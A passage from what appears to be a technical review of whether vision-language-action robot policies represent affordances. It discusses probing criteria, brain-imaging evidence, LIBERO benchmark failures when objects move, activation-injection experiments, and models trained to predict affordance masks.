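Khetarpal and colleagues also argue that representing affordances helps an agent that plans by comparing actions. The agent can plan faster if it ignores actions that wouldn't work, and it has less to learn if it models only the others. This argument is weaker for a VLA that produces motor commands without explicitly comparing alternatives.

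### Affordances as predictions

Graves, Günther and Luo (2020), in *Affordance as general value function*, think of perceiving an affordance as predicting what a way of acting would lead to. In reinforcement learning, a value function predicts the total reward that an agent can expect if it keeps following a given policy. A general value function does the same for any quantity that a single number can express, such as distance travelled or coffee spilled:

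*V*(*s*) = expected value of *c*₁ + γ*c*₂ + γ²*c*₃ + …

Here *c*₁ is the quantity after the first step, *c*₂ after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily later steps count. Suppose reaching round to the handle would spill nothing in the first step, 10 ml in the second and 20 ml in the third. With γ = 0.9, *V* is 0 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 20 = 25.2. A robot could make such a prediction for each grasp and each consequence that matters.

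The two definitions agree if γ is 1 and *c* is 1 when a grasp succeeds and 0 at every other step. *V* is then the probability of success, or 1 − *d* in the mug example. But Graves and colleagues' definition doesn't need a cut-off, and its predictions can cover a long stretch of behaviour with good and bad consequences. They give the example of a self-driving car turning left across traffic. The junction's affordances may change from a safe turn to a collision within half a second.

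They also claim that this counts as direct perception. A trained network can go from sensor readings to the prediction without measuring the mug or simulating the grasp step by step. Liao and Holz would probably describe the same network as inferring an internal affordance. The two papers therefore disagree about what to call a computation that both could accept, and researchers can look for it in a robot without settling that disagreement.

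### Affordances in the human brain

Clemens Bartnik, Iris Groen and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam have looked for affordances in the human visual system. Their main results, published in *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior* (2025), concern six ways of getting around: walking, cycling, driving, swimming, boating and climbing.

Bartnik and Groen (2023) describe the design in an interim report, *Humans and CNNs see differently*. They chose 231 photographs of indoor, natural and man-made outdoor scenes, without prominent objects, people or animals. Online, 152 people labelled the scenes' possible actions, objects, materials and other properties, with about 22 people labelling each property of each photograph. Volunteers then saw 90 of the photographs in a brain scanner. In different sessions, they identified possible actions, identified objects, or did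 an unrelated task at the centre of the screen.

The researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare people's labels with brain activity. For each of the 4,005 pairs among the 90 photographs, they calculated how much the action labels differed and how much the activity in a brain region differed. If scenes that allow similar actions also produce similar activity, the two lists of differences correlate.

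Objects can explain only part of this correlation. In the interim report, differences in the action labels correlated at 0.3 on average with differences in other properties, while the other properties correlated at 0.61 on average with one another. In *Unveiling task-dependent action affordance representations*, Bartnik, Vukšić and colleagues (2024) scanned 20 people and found that the other properties together explained only about 20% of the variance in the action labels. The 2025 paper concludes that brain regions specialised for scenes represent these affordances independently of objects, surface materials and the type of scene.

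The paper also reports that the result didn't depend on what people were doing in the scanner. The signal persisted even when the task had nothing to do with moving around, which suggests that it reflects affordances rather than invitations. The 2024 abstract is less clear-cut, because it reports a better match during the action and object tasks than during the unrelated one. Perhaps the signal is present during all the tasks but stronger when people attend to the scene.

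*Temporal misalignment in scene perception* (2025) reports that affordance information appears in recordings of the brain's electrical activity within 200 milliseconds of seeing a scene, at different times from information about objects and simple image features. *Early spatiotemporal dynamics of navigational affordance coding in the dorsal visual cortex* reports that information about possible paths through a scene tends to be strongest in early visual cortex. Early visual areas respond mainly to simple features such as edges, so part of that signal may reflect features that happen to accompany open paths.

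The researchers ran the same comparison on artificial networks. Those trained to classify objects or scenes matched people's object labels better than their affordance labels. Training on the affordance labels improved the match, but no tested network fully captured people's judgements. *Distinct representation of navigational action affordances in human behavior*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the match was closest when the researchers combined visual features with a multimodal language model. According to the University of Amsterdam's *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025), GPT-4 was also worse than people at estimating possible actions.

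Groen explains the gap by saying that people connect what they see to experience in a physical world, whereas AI models exist only in a computer. If this is right, networks trained on robot data should do better than networks trained only on images. The comparison didn't test this because it covered only vision and language networks, including GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The brain data also can't separate "a person can climb this" from "this is steep and has footholds", because all the volunteers had human bodies. Nor did anyone alter the brain activity to see whether people would judge the scenes differently.

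### When information counts as representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any set of activations a representation. Philosophers usually mean something stricter. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns their requirements into three criteria for language models. The activations must contain information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding presents the criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than a complete definition.

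A probe addresses only the first criterion, because later layers may be unable to use the information it decodes, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes one way to test for use, called amnesic probing, in which researchers remove the information about a property from the activations and measure how behaviour changes.

The third criterion matters because people often want to explain a model's mistakes. Harding imagines a language model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher who suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation can be true only if the model represents parts of speech and got this one wrong.

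A robot's failure could have a similar explanation. Suppose a probe indicates that the model predicts a handle grasp will work, the arm reaches for the handle, and the mug tips over. If changing the activations beforehand would have sent the arm to the rim, a mistaken representation probably contributed to the accident. If the change would have had no effect, the cause is elsewhere, perhaps in how the model turned a sound choice into movement.

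Applying the criteria to a VLA raises a further problem, because they refer to the system's task. Harding notes that language models are trained in stages with different objectives. The same is true of a VLA's backbone. A feature that helps it describe pictures of mugs might remain without helping to control the arm.

### Five tests for a robot model

Harding's criteria apply to any property. For affordances, researchers also have to rule out properties that usually accompany them, such as being a mug or standing near the arm. The criteria and the definitions together lead to five tests:

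1. *The information is decodable.* In scenes that the probe has never encountered, it should predict whether a grasp would succeed. It should also outperform a similar probe that receives the camera images and joint state directly. Otherwise the network may simply have passed its inputs along.
2. *It goes beyond object identity.* Most mugs in most kitchens are graspable, so a probe that detects mugs will score well. The test needs pairs of identical mugs, one standing free and the other wedged behind a kettle, and unfamiliar objects that the gripper could pick up.
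3. *It depends on the candidate action.* For one and the same scene, the prediction should differ between the rim, the sides and the handle, including for grasps that the robot isn't about to make. If someone turns the handle towards the arm, the prediction for the handle should improve, while the prediction for the rim stays roughly the same. Researchers can fit a separate probe for each grasp or use an action-conditioned probe, which takes the action as a second input.
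4. *It depends on the body.* With a 6 cm gripper in place of the 9 cm one, the prediction for the side grasp should change from success to failure, and the prediction for the rim shouldn't. The cameras or joint readings have to register the swap.
5. *It guides behaviour.* If researchers edit the activations so that the rim grasp appears unworkable, the robot should choose another grasp in complete rollouts. In some of the robot's failures, the prediction should have been wrong beforehand, and correcting it should make success more likely.

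Researchers using a simulator can label the untried grasps for the third test by restoring the scene and trying each grasp in turn. With a real arm, someone has to put the mug back in the same place and refill it each time.

A network that has only controlled one gripper will probably fail the fourth test. On a theory like Millikan's, it might still represent what fits that gripper, just as an animal can represent what it can eat without representing what other species can eat. Experiments with only one gripper can't distinguish whether the network represents what fits the gripper or just the mug's width, but the difference may not matter to an engineer who never changes the gripper.

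The brain study provides good evidence on the first two tests, some on the third because the labels distinguish six actions, and none on the fourth or fifth. *Representation of navigational affordances and ego-motion in the occipital place area* reports that one of the brain's scene regions responded both to open doorways and to the direction in which the viewer appeared to be moving. But this concerns how the viewer moves, not whether a wider or narrower person could get through.

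### The ecological reply

Ecological psychologists can object that a researcher may decode a prediction that the system never makes. In *Embodiment*, Clark describes how a baseball fielder catches a high ball by continually adjusting their run so that the ball appears to travel in a straight line. This brings them to the right place without having to calculate where the ball will land. Yet a researcher who recorded the fielder's brain activity halfway through the run could probably decode the landing place, because the fielder's speed and direction correlate with it. A probe that predicts successful grasps may likewise pick up how well an approach is going so far.

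The fifth test partly guards against this. If the fielder's brain contains no separate estimate of the landing place, editing what the probe reads shouldn't send the fielder neatly to a new place, but it might make them stumble.

Clark's sunflower is a harder case. Evolution shaped its internal states to vary with the position of the sun. They help to turn the plant, and a bright lamp could presumably mislead them. This comes close to meeting all three of Harding's criteria, but Clark, like many others, doesn't think that a sunflower represents the sun. It follows the sun only while sunlight reaches it, whereas thinking can concern things that are absent or don't exist. In *Body Language*, the philosopher Mark Rowlands also requires that a representation can be decoupled from what it represents. *Are minimal representations still representations?* goes further, arguing that none of these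 pared-down notions of representation applies to action itself, and that continuous mutual influence between brain, body and surroundings explains it better.

Defenders of representation can point to the third test, which includes grasps that never happen. If a network encodes how the handle grasp would turn out while the arm reaches for the rim, it encodes something about an event that doesn't occur. The ecological reply is that the possibility of that grasp is still present in the scene. The handle is in view, and the light may already specify whether the gripper could close on it.

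Clark describes an early robot that dealt more clearly with absent things. The mobile robot TOTO could return to places it had visited. Lynn Andrea Stein's extension, METATOTO, used a floor plan to feed simulated sonar readings into the same control system. The robot could then explore a route virtually before driving it, and find its way to places it had never been. Clark expects more evidence of internal representations, though perhaps action-oriented ones, in tasks that depend more on absent or abstract things.

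Handling a full mug with a closed lid would be a modest task of this sort. If the robot watched someone pour the coffee and then close the lid, a model that receives past camera frames, such as π0.7, might still have a frame that shows the pouring. An experimenter could check whether the model then predicts a spill from a fast tilt. Even if it does, an ecological psychologist might say that the model picked up information spread over time, as Gibson thought animals do. But once the pouring is older than the camera history, the network may have no basis for representing how full the mug is until the arm lifts it.

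## The sceptical view: policies replay learned movements to remembered places

Sceptics think that fine-tuned VLAs often head for remembered places even when they succeed, so a search for affordances in them would find little. For example, if a gripper closes on the empty spot where a mug used to stand, its policy has not registered what the robot can now grasp. The evidence comes from tests that move objects and experiments that overwrite a policy's activations.

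### Moving the objects

The LIBERO demonstrations vary the positions of objects very little. According to *ManipScope* (2026), in most tasks in the LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Goal suites, each object's starting position varies only within a 2 cm by 2 cm area. In LIBERO-Object the areas are 5 cm by 5 cm, and the target object occupies one of just two positions across all ten tasks. A network can therefore do well by associating each object's name with a position. The standard test won't expose this, because it repeats the training tasks with barely visible differences in where objects start, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025).

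Zhou and colleagues built harder versions of the tasks and ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on them. When objects changed places, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero in all four suites, and those of π0.5 fell to between 8% and 38%. Some failures looked very much like replay. In one task, the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup but still told the policy to pick up the salad dressing, and it grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the arm made the grasping motion in empty air.

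Most of the object moves behind this collapse were larger than the slight ones Grant and colleagues describe. According to *RageVLA* (2026), LIBERO-PRO has two position tests, and its leaderboard uses the one in which two to four objects swap regions. In LIBERO-Object, a randomly chosen object also takes the target's old position, as *RHO* (2026) reports, so a policy that goes there will find the wrong object. When Zhou and colleagues varied the distance in a separate test, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 units, and π0.5 beyond roughly 0.4. If these units are metres, as is usual in this kind of simulator, even the shorter distance is 20 cm.

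A second benchmark gave milder results. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Fei, Wang and colleagues moved target objects without changing the relations mentioned in the instruction, or added unfamiliar objects to the scene. Across both kinds of change, π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 70.4%. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements, fell from 97.1% to 77.1%. Extra objects hardly affected π0 and several other models, but moving the target hurt them much more. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models rely on memorised positions. That may be right for larger moves, but a policy that ignored the target's actual position would probably have done worse.

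Changing the arm's starting pose reduced success far more, to 6.6% for π0. A policy that remembered only where the soup usually stands could still reach that place from a new starting pose, while one that replayed a fixed series of relative movements would end up in the wrong place. The result therefore fits remembered movements better than remembered places, although π0 may just perform badly from poses it has rarely seen. Vision matters in either case, since success fell to nearly zero when Fei and colleagues replaced every camera image with a black frame.

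Newer models do better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus as a whole, about two points more than π0.5. Exchanging objects remains much harder:

| Suite, after objects exchange places | π0 | π0.5 | Video Prediction Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 0% | 20% | 54% |
| LIBERO-Object | 2% | 17% | 58% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0% | 38% | 37% |
| LIBERO-10 (long tasks) | 0% | 8% | 20% |

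These figures come from *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026). Adding a memory to π0.5 also helped, raising average success from 25.7% to 43.1% in *PREM* (2026). But *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) reports 0% success on five tasks with swapped objects, even after further training with reinforcement learning.

Averages can also hide what a policy has learned. *RHO* reports that in LIBERO-Object, π0.5 picked up the barbecue sauce in every attempt after an exchange and the butter in 54%, but almost never succeeded with most other objects. This looks more like a few lucky positions than a general ability to find things. But the test may also be hard for other reasons. The AI agent that *RHO* describes, which writes programs for the robot, had no training on LIBERO and so had no demonstrated positions to remember, yet it succeeded in only 12.2% of these attempts.

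### Names that stand for places

Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, tested whether models learn object names as positions. The target stands in the centre of the scene in five LIBERO-Object tasks and in the top-right corner in the other five. Li told the models to pick up the cream cheese in all the centre tasks and the alphabet soup in all the corner tasks. The instruction named the wrong object in most tasks, but π0 still picked up the task's original target in 94% of attempts and OpenVLA-OFT in 99%. Two other VLAs did so in 86% and 90%.

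Li then moved the targets to positions other than the centre and the corner, and all four models failed every time. The arm went to the target's original position, picked up whatever was there and dropped it in the basket. The models seem to have linked "cream cheese" to something like "the thing in the middle". The words had some effect, since π0's success rate dropped from 98% to 28% when Li replaced the instruction with blanks. Newer models may connect names to places less directly. Grant and colleagues found that changing the object's name made no detectable difference to where π0.5's arm finally stopped.

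The same paper also contains good evidence against the simplest version of the sceptical view, on which a policy can only repeat complete demonstrations. π0 had learned to put the cream cheese in a bowl and to put the bowl on a cabinet, but it couldn't put the cream cheese on the cabinet. Li recorded π0's activations at the instruction tokens during demonstrations of each task and averaged them, which gave one set, *T*₁, for the first task and another, *T*₂, for the second. During the new task, Li added

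(1 − 2α)(*T*₁ − *T*₂)

to the live activations, while α rose steadily from 0 to 1. This pushes the policy towards the first task at the start, does nothing at the halfway point, and pushes it towards the second task at the end. Over 20 new combinations of this sort, success rose from 9% to 83%. Simply switching from one task's instruction to the other's partway through was enough for 69%. π0 had therefore stored parts of its movements in a form that it could combine into paths that nobody had demonstrated.

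The parts still led to fixed places. In one task, a carton of orange juice stood where the wine bottle had been during training, and the bottle stood elsewhere within reach. When Li used the activations and the instruction for picking up the wine bottle, the arm went to the bottle's old position and took the orange juice. Four tasks of this type succeeded 85% of the time on average because π0 moved to the named object's training position regardless of where the object now was.

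### Injecting one task's activations into another

To find the mechanism behind such failures, Grant and colleagues used activation injection, which overwrites a policy's activations during task B with activations recorded during task A. In π0.5, they did this in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, at all 50 positions of the action chunk. They checked whether the resulting commands were closer to those from an ordinary run of task A or of task B.

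They measured closeness with the cosine between two commands, which is 1 if both point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The comparison is

Δ = cos(injected, A) − cos(injected, B)

A case counts as an override if Δ is greater than 0.05, and as a near-tie if Δ is between −0.05 and 0.05. Suppose task A calls for a movement straight left, task B calls for one straight ahead, and the injected policy moves the gripper 8 mm left and 6 mm ahead. The cosines are 0.8 and 0.6, so Δ is 0.2. This counts as an override even though the gripper moves in a direction between the two. A high override rate therefore means that the movements were often closer to task A's than to task B's, but they may still have differed from task A's.

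| Model | Override rate, near-ties left out | Override rate, near-ties included | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

Only π0.5 gives a clear result on both measures. For X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 (an older relative of GR00T 2), the figures in the third column use a different comparison, based on how the gripper actually moved. By that comparison, GR00T N1.5 rarely followed task A, even though it never completed task B. The near-chance figure of 52.1% for SmolVLA, a small model with 450 million parameters, averages two different experiments. Injection into the action expert gave 78.6%, and injection into the backbone gave 25.6%.

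Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's lower rate to the way its backbone and action expert take turns exchanging information. Part of the difference may also come from their method, because they replaced a layer's entire output in π0.5 but could replace only what one component of each layer adds to the activations in SmolVLA.

The controls rule out the possibility that any large disturbance would have the same effect. When Grant and colleagues injected random activations of the same overall size into π0.5, the movement was closer to task A in 45.5% of 200 episodes, which is about chance. An equal mix of recorded and live activations still produced task A's behaviour in 34 of 35 episodes. The effect was no weaker in a policy fine-tuned on a tenth of the data.

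Another control gives less support to the idea of a stored program. Shuffling the recorded time steps before injecting them still gave override rates of 70% to 87%, so the measure depends only partly on the order of the movements. When Grant and colleagues compared the shapes of whole paths instead, 87% of 338 episodes were closer to task A.

The choice of tasks is also a problem. Most of the π0.5 episodes, apparently 1,614 of 1,968, come from LIBERO-Goal, in which all ten tasks share one layout. If task A's object is in the same place in both runs, an arm that follows task A will reach that place whether the activations encoded the object or its position. Researchers have to move the object to distinguish between these explanations.

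### The test on a physical arm

Grant and colleagues did this with a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and the fine-tuned model completed these tasks in 76% of attempts. One task was to put a soft toy in a bowl, and another was to stack a gray block on a blue one. When they told the arm to move the toy but injected the activations for stacking, it attempted to stack the blocks in all 26 trials. When they told it to stack the blocks but injected the activations for moving the toy, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 trials and reached for the toy but failed to grasp it in the other eight. Without injection the arm never did the wrong task, and with random activations it did so once in 48 trials.

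They then moved the object from the recorded task by 10 to 15 cm and injected the activations again. In 50 of 50 trials the arm went to the recorded position and the gripper closed on nothing. When two blocks had swapped places, the robot stacked them smoothly in the wrong colour order. Moving the object by even about a centimetre made the grasp fail. Grant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned VLAs learn "coordinate-bound motor programs", and that this can explain why the models do badly when objects move.

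### What the last two layers can show

The result doesn't support that conclusion, because the injection took place in the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert (layers 16 and 17, counting from 0). After them, the network only has to convert the activations into movement. Even someone who believes that VLAs represent affordances would expect the final layers to encode motor commands.

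Flow matching makes it possible to work out what the injection does. A chunk is the initial random noise plus the sum of the steps that the action expert takes from there. Those steps depend on the activations in the last layer, so overwriting the activations also fixes the steps. Suppose one recorded command was 1.0 and started from a noise value of 0.3. The steps must have added 0.7. If the injected run starts from a noise value of −0.2, the same steps lead to 0.5. In general,

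injected command = recorded command + (new noise − recorded noise)

In the simulated experiments, the noise differed between the two runs. Grant and colleagues checked two examples and found that the error was more than twice as large as the action itself in one and more than three times as large in the other. This probably helps to explain why the average cosine similarity with task A's actions was only 0.55 across 35 fully injected episodes. On the physical arm they reused the recorded noise, so the last term is zero and the injected command equals the recorded one exactly.

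The camera images therefore didn't influence the arm's movement during the injection. A policy could perceive a mug perfectly, compare several grasps, choose the best one and write the commands for it into layer 17. If researchers recorded those activations, moved the mug 12 cm and then injected the recorded activations, the arm would go to the old position, so this policy would also miss the mug in 50 of 50 trials. The test can't distinguish it from a policy that remembers only places.

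Activation injection can separate an object from its usual place only if later layers can still combine the recorded activations with the new scene. Overwriting the last two layers leaves no later layers to do this.

Without injection, the same policy reached for the displaced object when given the instruction for the recorded task. Grant and colleagues mention this without giving a count, and they accept that the fixation on coordinates comes from the injected activations. So this fine-tuned policy did use the object's current position when nothing was injected. The injection shows that late activations are enough to determine the movement, which matters for anyone worried about tampering, but it reveals little about how the policy chose that movement.

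It isn't clear that the activations encode coordinates in the workspace either. In LIBERO, π0.5 outputs changes in the gripper's position, so the same series of changes from the same starting pose always ends in the same place. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the positions might be relative to the scene. They suggest shifting the entire simulated world to find out, but haven't tried it.

### Injection at other points in the network

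Overwriting activations further from the output would be a better test, but the results so far are hard to interpret. In SmolVLA, injecting activations into the action expert tended to send the arm to the wrong place, while injecting them into the backbone usually made the arm stall. Grant and colleagues take this as evidence that the backbone selects the goal and the expert generates the movement, but we can't tell from a stalled arm whether the goal was an object or a position.

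Overwriting every layer of π0.5's backbone in 34 LIBERO-Spatial episodes, while keeping the correct instruction for task B, reduced success from 100% to 20.6%. In LIBERO-Goal, the same intervention reduced success to 0.4%, and overwriting only layer 16 of the action expert reduced it to 1.3%. But giving the policy another task's instruction, without overwriting anything, also reduced success in LIBERO-Goal to zero. These figures show only how often the policy failed at task B, not where the arm went.

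OpenVLA-OFT has no separate action expert. Grant and colleagues injected activations into its first layer, its last layer, three layers in between, or all five at once. In LIBERO-Goal, injecting into all five gave an override rate of 100%, and the first layer alone was apparently enough. But that suite keeps every object in the same place. If an early injection also replaces the activations for the camera images, the network in effect receives the old scene, and any competent policy would act on it.

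A decisive version would move the object and replace only the activations that carry the instruction, leaving the image activations alone. Li's orange juice experiment comes close. Li changed π0's activations only at the instruction tokens, so the model still received live images of the rearranged scene and could have used them in all its later computation to locate the wine bottle. The arm went to the bottle's old position anyway. This is stronger evidence for the sceptical view than the 50 trials on the physical arm, and it agrees with how π0 behaved when Li moved the targets without any intervention.

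### How far the sceptical case reaches

The best-supported claim is that VLAs fine-tuned on demonstrations with almost fixed layouts often learn to go to particular places. This may be because, when the cream cheese is always in the middle, going to the middle imitates the operator as well as going to the cream cheese does, and may be easier to learn. *ManipScope* contrasts LIBERO with some tasks in another benchmark, RoboTwin. The demonstrations for those tasks scatter blocks over an area of 56 by 13 cm, so a remembered position can't replace the instruction. Failures in LIBERO therefore don't show that a VLA trained on more varied layouts would also go to remembered places. None of these experiments included π0.7 or Gemini Robotics 2.5.

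Even in LIBERO, the policies do more than replay fixed commands. On the UR10e, an exact replay failed when the object had moved by about a centimetre. Starting positions in LIBERO vary by up to several centimetres, yet π0 and π0.5 usually succeed. The objects and arms differ, so the comparison is rough, but the policies probably use the images to correct their approach near a familiar place. They can still fail within the normal range of layouts. In one long LIBERO task, π0.5 failed on all 25 layouts in a batch of consecutive starting layouts, but succeeded on 23 of 25 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring batches.

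A sceptic could also accept that a policy tracks where objects are and still doubt that it represents affordances. Reaching for a mug in a new position requires information about where the mug is, but not about whether the gripper can grasp it. Comparing how the policy reaches for a free mug and for one wedged behind a kettle would help to show whether it uses both kinds of information, since a policy that only tracks position would reach for both mugs in the same way.

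## The engineering view: train the model to state affordances

Engineers who want to build affordances into a model argue that imitation alone doesn't reliably teach it what objects allow a robot to do. *AffordVLA* (Kong, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that recognises a skillet but may grasp the pan itself instead of the handle. The paper attributes this to the backbone's pretraining, which favours recognising whole objects and scenes over finding the part that matters for an action. *AffordanceVLA* (Yu, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in π0. When told to press a toaster's button, the arm often closed its gripper as if still picking something up.

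These engineers usually mean something narrower by "affordance" than ecological psychologists do. Their models typically predict where in the camera image the robot should act to carry out the current instruction. For "pick up the mug" this might be the handle, and for "pour water into the mug" the opening. When Yu and colleagues changed the instruction but kept the image, the predicted region moved. Because the region depends on the instruction, it is closer to an invitation than to an affordance.

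### Where the affordance enters

AffordVLA, Afford-VLA and AffordanceVLA are three different systems, so it is easier to tell them apart by their authors.

Kong and colleagues use affordances only during training. A vision-language model turns the instruction into the name of a part, such as "hammer handle", and a segmentation model computes image features that emphasise this part. They then train the VLA, which uses the backbone of π0.5, to make its visual features in layer 12 of 18 resemble the segmentation model's. After training, the robot runs without the extra models at about the same speed as with π0.5, but it doesn't display a mask (a marked region of the image).

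In *Afford-VLA* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the model predicts a mask while the robot is working and passes features from the masked region to the part that generates the movement.

Yu and colleagues add three predictions between the backbone and the action expert of π0: what the target object looks like, where to touch it, and its three-dimensional shape, size, position and orientation. The action expert uses all three, along with information from the backbone.

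*Affordance Field Intervention* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the VLA unchanged and adds a separate 3D map. GPT-4o names the current target, a segmentation model finds it in the image, and a depth camera locates it in space. The system then gives each small cube of the workspace a penalty that rises with distance from the target and closeness to obstacles. If the gripper has almost stopped while still far from the target, the system treats this as a sign that the policy is stuck on a memorised path. It moves the gripper back to the recent position with the lowest penalty, visits several low-penalty positions nearby, and uses the policy to generate candidate movements from each. The robot carries out the candidate whose path has the lowest total penalty.

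### From tokens to a mask to a movement

The model by Wang and colleagues has the most explicit path from affordance to action. Its backbone is Qwen3-VL, with about four billion parameters. For each camera view, the model adds four tokens to the image and instruction tokens. These four start from learned values and take in information from both the image and the instruction as they pass through the layers. A small decoder then compares them with the features of image patches in a 16 by 16 grid and gives each patch a score.

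The model selects the 16 highest-scoring patches, averages their features, and appends the result as an extra token to the action head's input sequence. The action head, which serves as an action expert, then generates a chunk of eight commands by flow matching.

Two training signals shape the scores. The first comes from RAGNet, a separate model that marks the relevant region in every frame of the demonstrations. If a patch has score *g*, the model's probability that it belongs to the region is

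σ(*g*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*))

The loss for that patch is −ln σ(*g*) if RAGNet marked it, and −ln(1 − σ(*g*)) if not. Suppose RAGNet marks two patches on the mug's handle and the model scores them 2 and −1. The probabilities are 0.88 and 0.27, and the losses are 0.13 and 1.31, so training mainly raises the second score.

The other signal is the error in the predicted movement. Selecting exactly 16 patches would normally block this signal, because a slight change in one score usually leaves the same 16 patches selected and the movement unchanged. Wang and colleagues therefore use a straight-through estimator. The model computes the movement from the 16 selected patches, but training propagates the error back as if the model had used a smoothly weighted average of the patches. A patch whose features would have reduced the error then gets a higher score, even if RAGNet didn't mark it. The mask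 can thus drift from RAGNet's labels towards whatever helps this robot imitate its demonstrations.

Training starts with 4,000 steps on the masks alone, with the backbone and the action head frozen. For the next 140,000 steps, the action head receives the model's own masks, and the two losses count equally.

### Gains over the same model

These comparisons come closest to isolating the affordance component:

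| Model and test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, LIBERO | 95.4% | 97.4% |
| Yu and colleagues, LIBERO | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| Yu and colleagues, CALVIN (average number of tasks completed in a row, out of five) | 3.93 | 4.33 |
| Xu and colleagues, π0.5 on LIBERO-Spatial with targets moved | 54.0% | 75.7% |
| Xu and colleagues, π0.5 on LIBERO-Object with targets moved | 56.4% | 73.2% |
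| Xu and colleagues, π0 on a real arm, four tasks | 62% | 84% |

Wang and colleagues also tested intermediate versions. A model that predicted masks without passing them to the action head reached 95.9%, and one that received masks from an outside model reached 96.5%. Most of the small gain therefore depended on the action head receiving the mask. But a version in which the movement error couldn't adjust the mask fell to 91.3%, worse than having no affordance component. On a real arm, the full model put a cup on a plate in 80% of 20 attempts and succeeded with a fork and a bowl in 70%. The researchers compared these results only with other models, so the mask's contribution on hardware is unknown.

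Yu and colleagues control well for the simulated gains in the table, because the model without affordances trained on the same additional robot data. Their larger gains are harder to interpret. On LIBERO-Plus, their model had a success rate of 62.9%, against 45.5% for π0, but it had also trained on a large set of simulated robot demonstrations. A version that learned affordances without those demonstrations reached only 44.2%. π0.5, which makes none of these forecasts, scored 84.2%. On a real arm, the full model achieved 88% on basic tasks and 83% on complex ones, against 71% and 45% for π0, but this comparison also lacked a control trained on the same data.

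Kong and colleagues found that their alignment method helped a model reach 45% average success on simulated tasks about 5,200 training steps sooner. Their model beat π0.5 overall on eight tasks with a real arm. π0.5 did worse on most of these tasks when it was given the masks as an additional image, and the policy ran 4.8 times per second instead of 12.5. Kong and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar input disrupted the pretrained visual features. A mask that people can see may therefore not help the policy much.

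Xu and colleagues make the cleanest comparison, since the policy's weights are identical with and without the map. The map helps less as the target moves further. In one real task, with the target shifted 10 cm along one axis, π0 succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts without the map and 8 with it. At 15 cm, the map raised successes only from 1 to 3.

### What the gains reveal about ordinary VLAs

If ordinary VLAs already represented affordances and made full use of them, adding affordances should help very little. The gains count somewhat against that, but they don't show that the information was missing, since the original model may have contained it without using it. The added component also brings in knowledge from other models, such as RAGNet and GPT-4o, that were trained on different data, and it may help just by indicating where the target is.

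Wang and colleagues' first training stage is close to a probing experiment, because a small decoder learns to predict masks while the backbone stays frozen. Accurate masks at this stage would suggest that the backbone already contained the information. But Wang and colleagues report task success rather than the accuracy of these early masks, and the backbone had not yet learned to control a robot.

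The map used by Xu and colleagues contains no information about the gripper's abilities, so it would assign much the same costs to a mug and a smooth ball too large to grip if they stood in the same place. Yet when the map brought π0 closer to a displaced object, the movements π0 itself proposed completed the task more often. Many of the original failures were therefore probably failures to reach the object rather than to handle it. This supports the sceptics' view that the policy relies on remembered places, but it also suggests that the policy can adapt its grasp to what it sees once it is close enough.

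### Can an observer trust the mask?

A mask on the mug's handle states what the robot is about to do only if it reflects the process that produces the action. For models that write out reasoning before they act, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls the reasoning faithful if it meets this condition and functional if it improves performance. Gains in task success are evidence only that the reasoning is functional.

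Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness through interventions. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right" in a driving model's reasoning, the car should turn right, and the model shouldn't recover the original plan from the camera images. Their evidence is less direct. They compared a driving model before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes, and found that its planned paths often improved even when its stated reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

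In the model by Wang and colleagues, image information can also reach the action head without passing through the mask. The action head reads the averaged features of the patches the mask selects, but it also reads all the backbone's usual tokens, which carry information about the whole image and the instruction, so it could locate the mug from those alone. The average doesn't record where the selected patches were, so the action head can recover their location from it only if the patch features encode position.

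A direct test would keep the images and the instruction fixed, move the mask from the handle to the rim, and check where the gripper goes in complete rollouts. Wang and colleagues don't report such a test. The drop to 91.3% with a badly trained mask suggests that the action head doesn't ignore the mask, but a mask can disrupt a movement without determining where the gripper goes.

Yu and colleagues did alter the affordance features, but to teach the action expert to cope with mistaken forecasts. They added small random disturbances during training, which raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 61.3% to 62.9%. This may also have made the forecasts a worse guide to behaviour, because a policy that still reaches the handle when its map marks another spot isn't following the map.

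Experiments on written reasoning suggest that a model's actions may depend only weakly on what it states. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes tests on DeepThinkVLA, a model that generates text before each movement. Changing "grasp" to "release" in that text changed the gripper's closest distance to its target by only 0.1 mm on average. The edit changed 18.8% of the action chunks, fewer than replacing the text with gibberish did. Masks might influence movement more strongly than text, but someone would have to test this.

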